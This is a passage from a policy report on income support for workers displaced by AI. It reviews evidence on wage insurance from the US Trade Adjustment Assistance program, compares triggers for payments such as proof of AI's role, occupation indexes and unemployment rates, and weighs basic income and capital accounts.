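| 75% of the gap for two years, no cap (the rate in a Canadian trial) | $30,000 | 12% |
| Half the gap until age 65 | $150,000 | 50% |

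The time limit on payments matters far more than the subsidy rate. Even at the Canadian rate, workers bear 88% of the loss, because payments end after two years of a 15-year loss.

About 85% of TAA recipients never reached the benefit cap, and the average recipient collected about $5,600. The $50,000 pay limit would matter more if AI displaced well-paid office workers. For example, a software developer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would have received nothing.

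Wage insurance also lowers a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, in two ways. First, it raises the cost of turning down a job. Suppose the 50-year-old is drawing $2,500 a month in unemployment benefits and gets an offer of the $40,000 job, which pays $3,333 a month. Without wage insurance, turning it down costs $833 a month. The insurance adds another $833 to the job's monthly income, so turning it down costs $1,667. Second, it reduces the gain from waiting for a better offer. A $45,000 job pays $5,000 a year more than a $40,000 one, but the worker's income is only $2,500 higher while the insurance pays half the gap between the old and new wages.

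Wage insurance also gives workers a reason to search harder, because it makes any offer below their old pay worth more to them. Hyman and colleagues, who studied TAA's wage insurance, derive both effects from a standard model of job search. For someone with a large loss, the cap weakens the incentive to accept a lower-paying job. The 50-year-old would eventually collect the full $10,000 from either the $40,000 job or the $45,000 one, and so would lose no insurance money by holding out for better pay.

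Wage insurance could lead people to take a bad job too quickly and be stuck with the low wage when the payments stop after two years. But a long search can also hurt them, since wage offers tend to get worse the longer a person is out of work. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

### What happened to Americans who turned 50

Good evidence took a long time to arrive. Schochet and colleagues examined an early version of the program in their 2012 evaluation of TAA, but had serious doubts about their own comparison group. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compared people who lost their jobs at 50 to 54 with people who lost them at 45 to 49 and found small effects. This comparison hid some of the program's benefit because earnings after a layoff fall with age, so the older group would have done worse without wage insurance.

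The 2024 study compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Among workers covered by an approved TAA petition, only those aged 50 or over when they started a new job could choose wage insurance. The two groups should be much alike, since workers could not choose when they were laid off. A sudden jump in employment or earnings at age 50 would therefore suggest that the program caused it.

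Turning 50 has another consequence, though. The federal rules for disability benefits loosen at that age, and some people who might have worked qualify for benefits instead. Hyman and colleagues needed a group that faced the same disability rules without any wage insurance, and they found it in workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. Their estimate is

effect = (jump at 50 among approved workers) − (jump at 50 among denied workers)

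They linked the petitions to Census Bureau payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, yielding 28,000 approved and 48,500 denied workers. The table shows the results at the age cutoff.

| Outcome | Jump at 50, approved | Jump at 50, denied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job two years after the layoff | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | about +16 points |
| Earnings two years after the layoff, as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | about +14 points |
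| Total earnings over four years | about +$4,000 | about −$14,000 | +$18,260 |

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the end of the fourth. It also raised earnings by $18,260, excluding the insurance payments, or 27% of what workers just under 50 earned over the same period. Eligibility shortened the time people spent out of work by about three months, from nearly 18 months. About two thirds of the earnings gain came from the extra time in work, and the rest came from higher pay among those with jobs, mainly in the fourth year.

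Eligible workers did not end up in worse jobs. Their pay in the first full quarter back at work was $338 higher than that of slightly younger workers, a difference well within the margin of error. Their employers were about as old and as large, and their pay grew about as fast afterward. Their willingness to accept lower wages should have reduced their pay, but their wage offers also had less time to decline, and the two effects seem to have canceled out.

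Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance helped people move into growing industries, as supporters had hoped it would by cushioning their pay while they learned a new trade. More than 60% of the re-employed workers had changed industry within three years, but those who qualified for wage insurance were no more likely to do so, or to take a job in another county.

### How far to trust the estimate

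Most of the $18,260 comes from the denied workers. In a chart that Hyman and colleagues published with a summary of the study, denied workers just over 50 had earned about $14,000 less after four years than those just under 50. Subtracting that from the total leaves about $4,000 for the approved group, which is the source of the figure in the table above. If the disability rules explain the $14,000, the $18,260 estimate is sound, and wage insurance mostly prevented a fall in earnings. If denied workers over 50 earned less for some other reason, the estimate is too high.

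Age 55 provides a test of the disability explanation, because the disability rules loosen again but eligibility for wage insurance stays the same. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell sharply at 55, by about as much as denied workers' had at 50. This is good evidence that approved workers' employment and earnings would also have fallen at 50 without wage insurance.

It is harder to explain how employment rose by up to 17 points when so few workers seem to have received payments. Only about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who used TAA received wage insurance, which suggests that about one eligible worker in eight got a payment. Part of the answer is that the main sample covers plants where Hyman and colleagues expected high participation. Some people may also have searched harder because of the insurance and then found jobs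 that paid too much to qualify. Among younger workers who found jobs, 32% earned more than before or more than the program's pay limit.

Even so, the effect looks large for a program that only 53% of eligible workers had heard of, according to an earlier survey. When Hyman and colleagues used realistic figures in a model of job search, wage insurance shortened time out of work by about half a quarter, compared with a full quarter in the data. The model's figure is within the margin of error, which runs from roughly 0.25 to 1.75 quarters, so the true effect could be nearer half a quarter.

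Other checks mostly support the direction of the result. The estimated earnings gain ranged from $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly the sample favored high-participation plants. The effects were similar for men and women, for people with more and less education, and for counties with high and low unemployment. Hyman and colleagues also tried the method from Hyman's retraining study, which relies on some investigators being more lenient than others, and got larger estimates that were too imprecise to be useful.

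### Why it could pay for itself

A government that pays wage insurance spends money on the subsidy but gets some back, because people who return to work sooner draw fewer unemployment benefits and pay more tax. For each eligible worker,

net cost = payments + administration − unemployment benefits saved − extra tax

Hyman and colleagues estimate that payments average $2,970 per eligible worker, based on $5,600 for the average recipient and the 53% of workers who knew about the program. Administration adds $149. They estimate savings of $10,818, slightly over half of it from unemployment benefits. The government therefore saves a net $7,700 or so for every eligible worker, including those who never claim.

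Several of these choices are cautious. Many people who knew about the program never received a payment, so the $2,970 is probably too high. The calculation also leaves out any savings on disability benefits and training. The program still paid for itself when the calculation used only the approved workers' results, without subtracting those of the denied group.

A general program may not save as much on unemployment benefits, however. TAA could support people for about two years or longer, so a worker who found a job after 15 months instead of 18 saved the government three months of payments. Regular unemployment insurance would have run out long before then, so the faster return would save nothing. On the headline estimate, the extra tax alone would still exceed the program's cost of $3,119. If the earnings gain were only the $4,000 seen among approved workers, the extra tax would be roughly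 $1,100, and the program would cost the government about $2,000 per eligible worker. That is still much less than TAA retraining, which cost about $7,500 in tuition alone.

### Why Canada and Germany found less

The Canadian Earnings Supplement Project, a randomized trial, offered displaced workers in five cities 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for two years. The effects were modest, but the trial was small and few people used the offer, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to collect anything. In a follow-up survey, the evaluators found that the main barrier was workers' "inability to find suitable new full-time work in time."

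Germany's scheme, the Entgeltsicherung, paid workers aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second. Gesine Stephan and colleagues gave information about it to a randomly chosen group. This made more people aware of the scheme, but hardly any more used it, so the estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to show whether it worked. Workers had to apply before starting the new job, which may be one reason so few took part. Other German researchers found minimal effects. They reported that placement agencies took little interest in programs for older workers and that people had trouble getting approval for jobs outside collective bargaining agreements.

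Hyman and colleagues suggest that these rules might partly explain the difference. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so Canada's deadline would have excluded them. The pilot version of the American program also had a 26-week deadline and attracted few workers, and participation rose markedly after Congress relaxed the rules in 2009.

Another Canadian trial had results much closer to the American ones. The Self-Sufficiency Project paid welfare recipients half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. It raised employment and earnings and paid for itself. Because its participants were on welfare, it provides little evidence about people with long careers behind them, but it suggests that a generous payment for going back to work has a large effect when people have enough time to find a job.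 American experiments with cash bonuses for quick re-employment had much smaller effects, and the bonuses were about a tenth the size of the average wage insurance payment.

Restrictive rules probably don't explain the whole gap, since participation was low in the United States too. Most likely, the foreign schemes did less than a well-designed program could, and the American estimate is somewhat too high.

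### What could change at a larger scale

Employers could capture some of the money. If an uncapped scheme paid half the gap between a worker's old salary of $60,000 and their new one, a worker who would accept a total income of $40,000 could take a job paying only $20,000. A firm that knew its applicants had this insurance could offer less, leaving taxpayers to make up half the difference. Firms had little opportunity to do this under TAA because the government paid workers directly, employers did not know who qualified, and fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible. Employers would be much more likely to know about a national program. Firms competing for staff would still have to match one another's offers, so the risk is greatest where one employer dominates a town or many displaced workers apply for the same few jobs.

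People with wage insurance could also take jobs that others would have filled. The study cannot detect this because the program was too small to affect other people's chances of finding work. If each job taken from someone else cost the government as much in benefits and lost tax as it had gained, the program's public savings would still cover its costs until about 71% of the gain came at other people's expense. On the smaller estimate, the savings would cover the costs only if little or none of it did. Crowding out should be mild when employers are short of workers and severe when jobs are scarce.

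The method also measures the effect only on people who lost their jobs at about 50, most of whom had no college degree and had worked for firms hurt by imports. Younger workers might respond differently. A 30-year-old has decades to benefit from learning a new trade, so a subsidy might do more to encourage a change of industry. It might also tempt them to settle early for a job with poor prospects, which matters more with 35 years of work ahead. Nobody has tested either possibility in the American program because it never covered younger workers.

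### When wages keep falling or no job is on offer

Wage insurance works best for a single drop in pay followed by a stable job, but AI could cause a longer decline. If pay in the 50-year-old's $40,000 job fell to $35,000 during the first two years, an uncapped scheme would increase the payment by $2,500 a year. After two years the scheme would pay nothing, however far the wage fell.

After a second layoff, a scheme could measure the worker's loss from either the latest wage or the original one. If the worker moves from the $40,000 job to one paying $30,000, a scheme using the latest wage would pay $5,000 a year, although the worker now earns half as much as before the first layoff. Using the original $60,000, it would pay $15,000. The original wage is the fairer benchmark for an occupation in steady decline, but using it costs more.

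Wage insurance that requires a layoff pays nothing to workers who keep their jobs and accept lower pay. If two coworkers both went from $60,000 to $40,000, one through a layoff and a new job and the other through a pay cut, only the first would qualify.

Returning to work quickly may also be less valuable. In the American study, getting people back to work early protected their pay because employers were still offering roughly the old kind of work. A bookkeeper who hurries into another bookkeeping job might be laid off again a year later. The payments in that study did not make people more likely to leave their industry, so there is little reason to think they would steer workers away from occupations AI was about to take over.

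Wage insurance could modestly help people compete with machines. If a machine could do a job for $25,000 a year, a worker would have to accept about that much to keep the job. If the worker had been earning $60,000, insurance that covered half the loss would bring their income to $42,500 for as long as the payments lasted. But the machine might eventually cost less than a full-time worker on the federal minimum wage, about $15,000 a year, and then no legal wage would be low enough to compete.

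Wage insurance pays nothing to people who never find another job, and they have the largest losses. About one in five workers just under 50 in the American study had not found work within four years, and eligibility for wage insurance did not measurably change that share. In scenario (c), where the demand for labor falls everywhere, such workers would be typical, and the 50-year-old who lost all $716,000 of future earnings would have no claim.

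### What people are proposing

Most American proposals would extend wage insurance like TAA's to workers displaced for any reason. Economists have put forward such plans since 1984, and President Obama proposed a national program in 2016. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026), by Robert Litan, an economist who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, offers a strategy, with cost estimates, to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. His earlier proposals had subsidy rates, time limits and caps similar to TAA's.

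Whether such a plan is affordable depends mostly on how long it pays. If each of the 1.1 million workers a year in McKinsey's projection received $5,600, the average for TAA recipients, each year's group would cost about $6 billion. At the $10,000 maximum, it would cost $11 billion. If each worker had the 50-year-old's loss, paying half of it without a cap would cost $22 billion over two years, or about $131 billion in today's money over 15 years. These sums leave out any savings on benefits and any extra tax revenue, and they include some workers who would find jobs that paid as well as their old ones. For comparison, the whole TAA program spent $9.2 billion between 2009 and 2022.

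Cheap versions of wage insurance look affordable even under pessimistic assumptions, but they cover only a small part of a lasting wage loss. A version that covered half of the loss would be among the larger federal programs by cost.

Other groups would use wage insurance alongside training or unemployment benefits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy research institute, recommends designing and piloting wage insurance and applied training now, because economists disagree about how many jobs AI will create and both measures make sense across a range of outcomes. A pilot could include people in their thirties and high earners, whom TAA's rules left out, to test whether they respond as 50-year-olds did.

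Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's framework includes wage insurance among its measures for unemployment of around 5%, along with training grants and looser occupational licensing. At 10%, the framework's priority becomes expanded unemployment insurance. That order fits the evidence, since a subsidy for taking a job is most useful while employers are hiring, and cash for people without work becomes more urgent as jobs get scarce.

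*Resilient by Design* includes this change in a two-tier plan. Its AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became large and persistent, the plan would shift its emphasis from insurance to an income guarantee and do less to push people back to work. The 50-year-old could then fall back on the guarantee if no job came along, which wage insurance cannot offer. But the first tier is only for people displaced by AI, so someone would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused.

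## What should set off payments, and must AI be proved the cause?

Every insurance scheme needs a trigger, the measured event that starts or stops payments. A fire is an obvious trigger for fire insurance, but it is harder to identify when AI has taken someone's income, because employers usually have several reasons for a layoff and much of the damage so far comes from jobs they never filled. The table compares four possible triggers. Under the last, losing a job is enough, so it amounts to having no special trigger.

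| Trigger | Data it needs | How people could game it | Whom it misses | How fast it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that AI caused the layoff | Employers' reasons for each cut | Employers blame or deny AI, whichever is cheaper | People never hired, people whose pay falls, most small layoffs | Months, after an investigation |
| Index of AI's effect on an occupation | Pay and jobs by occupation | Employers change job titles, and trade groups lobby over the formula | People never hired, and early losers in each occupation | Weeks after the index crosses its threshold, which may take a year or more |
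| General unemployment rate | Monthly household survey | Firms and workers can hardly move it, but Congress can change the threshold | People who stop looking for work, and people whose pay falls | Months after unemployment rises |
| Any job loss | Payroll records and the reason the job ended | Workers and firms pass off a resignation as a layoff | People never hired, and people whose pay falls | Usually a few weeks |

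A scheme can use the unemployment rate to decide when to increase help, but it needs a separate rule for who gets that help, usually that the person has lost a job.

### Why AI's part in a layoff is hard to prove

Suppose a firm with ten bookkeepers loses its largest client, installs AI software in the same month, and lays off four people. Losing the client alone would have led to two layoffs. The software alone would have led to only one, because the client's complicated accounts would still have needed people. AI therefore caused two layoffs if we count the jobs that would have survived without the software, but one if we count the layoffs the software would have caused by itself. Under either count, we still wouldn't know which of the four people should be paid.

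AI can also destroy jobs at firms that don't use it. A translation agency may close because its customers switched to free AI software. Another company may cut staff to pay for data centers and blame AI, even though no machine has taken over their work. Officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had similar trouble tracing layoffs to imports.

### What employers have disclosed

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, generally 60 days ahead. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file these notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, which technology. After about a year, none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices had blamed AI or automation, according to The National Law Review. In *These states require companies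 to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says the question will be only a checkbox until employers know what counts and whether they must answer.

Employers blame AI much more readily in public. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. That was 21% of all announced cuts. The total fell 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

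New York's count covers imminent layoffs in one state, while Challenger's covers plans across the country, some of them years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The incentives also differ, because an executive who credits AI may impress investors, while the manager who fills in a state form gains nothing by ticking the box. Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast say that a plan citing AI must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

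Two other states now require more. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers have had to state whether layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or another technology, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. California's governor signed a more detailed law, SB 951, on September 30 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, 2026). If AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part," the employer must say so at the top of the notice and list the number of jobs, the occupations, the tasks to be automated and the type of system. The state will publish totals every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, though the act sets none.

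These wordings would give different answers for the same event. AI plainly "contributed" to the bookkeepers' layoffs, in New York's wording, but lawyers could argue over whether it was a "substantial part" of the cause. The translation agency could truthfully tell Connecticut that its own use of AI had nothing to do with its closure. California's rule wouldn't cover the bookkeepers, because it applies to layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites with at least 75 employees. The amendment left those thresholds and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

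None of the three states requires employers to report jobs they have stopped filling. Earlier versions of California's bill would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Legislators replaced that requirement with a study due by January 2028. An analysis for the California State Assembly had warned that policymakers lacked reliable data on AI's role in hiring freezes and layoffs.

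In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026.

Better reporting would help researchers, but these answers would get less reliable if money depended on them. A firm that had to pay more into a fund after automating would have a reason to deny that it had automated. If taxpayers paid, the same firm might blame AI for every layoff and offer less severance. State officials could avoid having to determine the cause by automatically enrolling everyone who receives a WARN notice in benefits like TAA's, as OnLabor suggests. Payments would then depend on the size of the layoff, so the four bookkeepers would still get nothing.

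### Should the cause matter?

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues for separate cover, called AI Displacement Insurance. Workers whose whole industry shrinks can't wait for business to recover or move to a similar firm, so they need longer support and more retraining than unemployment insurance (UI) offers. Everyone would have to join, including freelancers and gig workers, and benefits would depend on a person's former pay, chances of finding work and need for retraining. Companies that used more AI would pay more. But the proposal includes no test of whether AI caused a job loss, although the scheme depends on one.

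*Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, also reserves its AI Adjustment Insurance for workers displaced by AI. *AI Disruption Plan*, by Horwitz and Moller (2026) for the think tank Third Way, would improve unemployment insurance for everyone, with automatic extensions when layoffs spike. But it would limit wage insurance to older workers whose pay falls because of AI.

Restricting eligibility keeps a generous scheme affordable. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, and Challenger's AI count is less than 1% of that. Paying two years of benefits to everyone who loses a job this way would cost far more than covering only the AI cases, and many recipients would have found work quickly anyway.

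Need is a weaker argument for limiting payments to workers displaced by AI. In the Goldman Sachs study, workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking took only slightly larger pay cuts than other displaced workers, though they fell further behind later. A 50-year-old laid off in a bankruptcy has nearly as strong a claim to support as one replaced by software.

Lawmakers may also choose the wrong workers to protect. The Argument cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, which found that automation hurt women already working as telephone operators, while later generations found other work. A program based on that history would protect experienced workers, but the clearest signs of harm from AI are among people in their early twenties. The Argument proposes strengthening UI, which covers laid-off workers whatever the cause.

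NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) makes the same case using the example of the pandemic, when Congress added a patchwork of new programs to unemployment insurance instead of reforming it. The Economic Policy Institute has a similar worry about defining who would qualify for AI-specific help.

A reader of The Argument's article objected that UI gives nothing to a student who never got a first job or to someone who quit to try contract work. The reader added that removing the rules that exclude such people, one by one, would turn UI into a universal basic income. The criticism of UI is fair, but most AI-specific schemes would exclude the student too, because they also require a job loss.

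How much it matters whether AI caused a job loss depends on the benefit. Wage insurance pays only people whose new jobs pay less than their old ones, so it already directs money to those who need help. Requiring proof that AI was responsible would mostly add delay. The requirement would save more money in a program that paid for two years out of work, so pressure for it will probably be strongest there.

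### Tracking occupations

An index for each occupation would spare officials from judging individual layoffs. The California Policy Lab, a research group, is working with the state's employment department on data that such an index could use. Its *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) matches benefit claims to claimants' occupations and to measures of how much of the work AI can do. The lab's *Technical Appendix Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* (2026) explains that the researchers score each task for its exposure to AI, then combine the scores by occupation. They use a federal database in which workers rate each task's importance to their job.

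AI helps people in some exposed occupations do more work, so an index can't treat exposure alone as harm. It would have to measure whether an occupation's claims, jobs or pay had worsened, and even then higher interest rates might be the cause of the decline. The government's main survey of occupational wages combines about three years of responses and comes out nearly a year late, which would delay payments based on it. Anyone who controls the formula can delay payment further, as the seller of SingularityShield could have done with its private index.

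Data on new benefit claims come out weekly, but they can miss a weak job market. Fortune (2026) reported that new claims stayed between 200,000 and 250,000 a week while unemployment rose from 4.2% to 4.4% in the year to February. Slow hiring fits this pattern better than Fortune's explanation, that many unemployed people don't apply for benefits. Slow hiring lengthens job searches and keeps beginners from finding work without causing layoffs. The experts Fortune consulted thought the share who don't apply had hardly changed since 2022, so that can't explain why unemployment rose while claims stayed in the same range.

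### Why Extended Benefits starts late

The United States already has a trigger based on unemployment. Congress created the Extended Benefits program in 1970 to lengthen UI automatically in states with high unemployment. Its basic rule depends on

insured unemployment rate = people drawing regular benefits / workers in jobs that UI covers

A state must offer up to 13 extra weeks when this rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

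Only about a quarter of unemployed people drew regular benefits in 2025, so the insured unemployment rate was far below the ordinary one, at about 1.3% of roughly 150 million covered workers. If ordinary unemployment rose to 7%, about 12 million people would be out of work. The insured rate would be about 2% if a quarter of them drew benefits and about 4% if half did, both below 5%. People also leave the count when their regular benefits run out, so long spells of unemployment can lower the rate just when workers need the extension.

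States may adopt a second rule based on the ordinary unemployment rate. It extends benefits by up to 13 weeks when the three-month average rate reaches 6.5%, and by up to 20 weeks at 8%, provided the average is at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. Many states have not adopted this rule permanently, and doing so would normally commit them to paying half the cost of the extra weeks.

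Even this rule takes months to respond. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 4% to 7% in January and stays there. The three-month average is 5% in January, 6% in February and 7% in March. The March figure comes out in April, and the extra weeks start about three weeks later, in May. That is soon enough for someone laid off in January with 26 weeks of regular benefits, but not for someone laid off then in Florida, whose 12 weeks end in the spring.

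The comparison with earlier years causes a worse problem if the loss lasts. If the rate is still 7% in the third year, it was also 7% in the same months of both previous years. It would now have to reach 7.7% for the extra weeks to continue, so they stop even though no more people have jobs. After the Great Recession, Congress temporarily let states look back three years to avoid this.

Anthropic also calls the Extended Benefits triggers late and uneven, and notes that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. It suggests an extension that would start automatically and apply uniformly across states.

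### Plans that change as unemployment rises

Anthropic's June framework ties its whole list of policies to the unemployment rate because the rate is widely understood and regularly measured.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer UI, payments to people who have used it up or can't find a first job, rules that manage the pace of displacement |
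| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with benefits moving toward a common floor, and possibly universal payments |

Under the common floor, benefits would gradually stop depending on a worker's old pay. Anthropic argues that this link is harder to justify when displacement lasts for years. It would also phase out some lower-tier measures as conditions approached the third tier.

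Ten percent unemployment is a late signal. In the financial crisis, unemployment passed 7% in December 2008 but did not reach 10% until October 2009, four months after the recession officially ended. The top threshold is unclear because the highest monthly rate since 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, but unemployment reached roughly 25% in the Great Depression. Anthropic would also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them. These measures matter because the unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear, as it did in November.

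Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells AI systems that could replace workers. Its framework mentions taxes on AI use only as a possibility in the top tier, so a high threshold would postpone a cost to the company. Using general unemployment as the trigger also means nobody has to decide whose AI displaced whom. But the framework supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including Anthropic, and in its second tier accepts rules on the pace of displacement.

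Marinescu's two tiers could operate side by side. AI Adjustment Insurance would support displaced workers for a limited time. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the dividend if jobs became scarce across the economy, and Marinescu argues that discouraging work would then be less of a concern.

The advantage of this design is that the government would already be paying everyone when a crisis came. If it raised the dividend too late, people would have too little money for a while, but they wouldn't have to wait for a new agency to find them.

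### A 7% unemployment rate

Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 7% over two years. Average pay falls 5%, firms hire few people, and layoffs stay near their usual level. The 50-year-old bookkeeper who earned $60,000 loses their job. A coworker keeps their job but accepts a pay cut to $40,000, and a 23-year-old can't find a first job in bookkeeping.

A scheme that required proof of AI's role would probably pay very few people, since layoffs have barely risen and no New York employer named AI in its layoff notices. The 50-year-old might win an appeal after some months.

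A contract tied to an index of an occupation's pay might not pay out either. If bookkeepers' average pay fell 15%, about 10 points more than everyone else's, a contract that covered only relative falls of more than 20% would pay nothing. An index of bookkeeping jobs might cross its threshold sooner, because it would reflect the lack of hiring.

Under the Extended Benefits rules, the 50-year-old would get up to 13 extra weeks, worth about $7,500 at $577 a week, in a state that uses the 6.5% threshold. In a state with only the basic rule, there would probably be no extension. The longest benefits in Senator Wyden's draft, 52 weeks, would not be available until unemployment reached 8.5%. In Anthropic's framework, 7% unemployment falls between the first two tiers. Wage insurance would be available, but few employers would be hiring, and the country would not have reached the tier that includes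 payments for new entrants.

Ordinary unemployment insurance would pay the 50-year-old first, usually within weeks and without proof that AI caused the job loss, but it would not make up for lower pay in the next job.

A sliding scale would avoid some of these gaps. If every point of unemployment above 5% added six weeks of benefits, the 50-year-old would get 12 extra weeks at 7% and 30 at 10%, and a small error in the rate would change benefits only slightly. The government could also base payments on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, which reflects job losses even among people who have given up looking for work.

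No national trigger would help the coworker or the 23-year-old unless the eligibility rules also changed. The jobseeker's allowance in the Wyden plan could cover the 23-year-old. Protecting the coworker would mean paying people whose wages fell while they kept their jobs. Officials could check the loss against payroll records, but employers could cut pay knowing taxpayers would make up part of the difference.

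## What could replace wages if they fell for good across the economy?

Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining all depend on most people keeping their wages. Suppose everyone without work gets $30,000 a year, and people with jobs share the cost equally. If q is the share of people without work, each worker pays

q / (1 − q) × $30,000

If workers split the cost of paying each unemployed person $30,000 a year, each worker would pay about $1,580 a year at 5% unemployment and $7,500 at 20%. At 50%, each would pay $30,000, or half of a $60,000 salary. At 80%, each would owe $120,000, twice that salary. Insurance moves money from people who kept their jobs to people who lost them, so it can't replace wages when too few people are still working.

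There may still be plenty of money outside the workers' insurance pool. Imagine 100 people who together produce $8 million a year, with $5 million going to wages and $3 million to the owners of capital. Machines then raise output to $10 million and cut wages to $1 million. Workers have lost $4 million and have only $1 million left to insure one another, but the owners' income has risen by $6 million, so the problem is now how to share national income.

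Insurance pays people who can show a loss, while a scheme that shares income can pay everyone who belongs to it. A 23-year-old whom no firm had hired would qualify. A 50-year-old who used to earn $60,000 would get the same as everyone else, however far their income had fallen. Governments could share income by sending people cash, giving them shares, holding shares on their behalf or guaranteeing them a job.

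### Regular cash

A universal basic income pays everybody the same amount. A negative income tax pays the most to people who earn nothing and less as their earnings rise:

payment = G − t × earnings

A negative income tax pays an amount G to someone with no earnings and reduces that payment at a rate t as earnings rise. If G is $12,000 and t is 30%, someone who earns $20,000 gets $6,000, and payments stop at $40,000. A basic income of $12,000 combined with an extra 30% tax on earnings leaves anyone earning up to $40,000 with the same income. The negative income tax moves far less money through the government, but officials have to know what everyone earns.

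The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion. Replacing a $60,000 salary for all of them would cost about $16 trillion a year, around half of current GDP.

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

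Older trials had similar results. Between 1968 and 1982, the federal government tested a negative income tax in several places. According to Philip Robins's 1985 review, husbands cut their work by about two weeks a year and wives by about three. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep it if they found a job. The recipients worked slightly more than other unemployed people and were more satisfied with their lives, although a change in benefit rules during the second year makes the effect on work hard to isolate.

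At this level of payment, most people would not stop working. But these trials took place while jobs were available. In scenario (c), where demand for labor falls everywhere, it would matter much less if some people chose to work less, and they might even leave more of the scarce jobs for others.

The trials are less informative about the other effects of a permanent national scheme. A thousand people spending $12 million a year can't change rents or wages in Texas. The recipients did not pay the taxes that would fund a national scheme, and they knew the money would end after three years, so few would have given up a career for it. In rural Kenya, economists avoided part of this problem by giving cash to so many households that it amounted to about 15% of the local economy. Prices barely rose. But the money came from foreign donors, and poor villages with idle workers and shops can expand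 output more easily than an American city can build housing.

Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Because the payment is universal and permanent, studying it can answer some questions that trials can't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found that the dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend probably led some people to work less while the extra spending created work for others.

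The payment is small and erratic, though. The findings in Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* list dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividend would replace less than 2% of a $60,000 salary. Because the payment can fall 60% in a year, as it did in 2023, a family can treat it as a bonus but can't rely on it for rent.

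Sperling argues that paying everyone the same amount spreads the money thinly over people who don't need it. He puts the yearly cost of Andrew Yang's proposed Freedom Dividend at over $3 trillion, and of a fund suggested by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at about $3.6 trillion. He calculates that for about $1 trillion less, the country could pay for 20 million public-service jobs at $75,000 each, child allowances and wage bonuses of $10,000, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people.

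He is right as long as most people still have wages, because an engineer with a secure salary doesn't need $12,000. His case is weaker in scenario (c), where most adults would qualify under any sensible test of need. Targeted programs also miss many of the people they are meant for, as unemployment insurance does. And well-paid people would pay some of the $3 trillion straight back in tax.

### Capital accounts

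A government could instead give people assets that pay them an income later. The United States took a step toward this in 2025, when Congress created Trump Accounts. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and since July 2026 families have been able to add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child generally can't withdraw it before 18.

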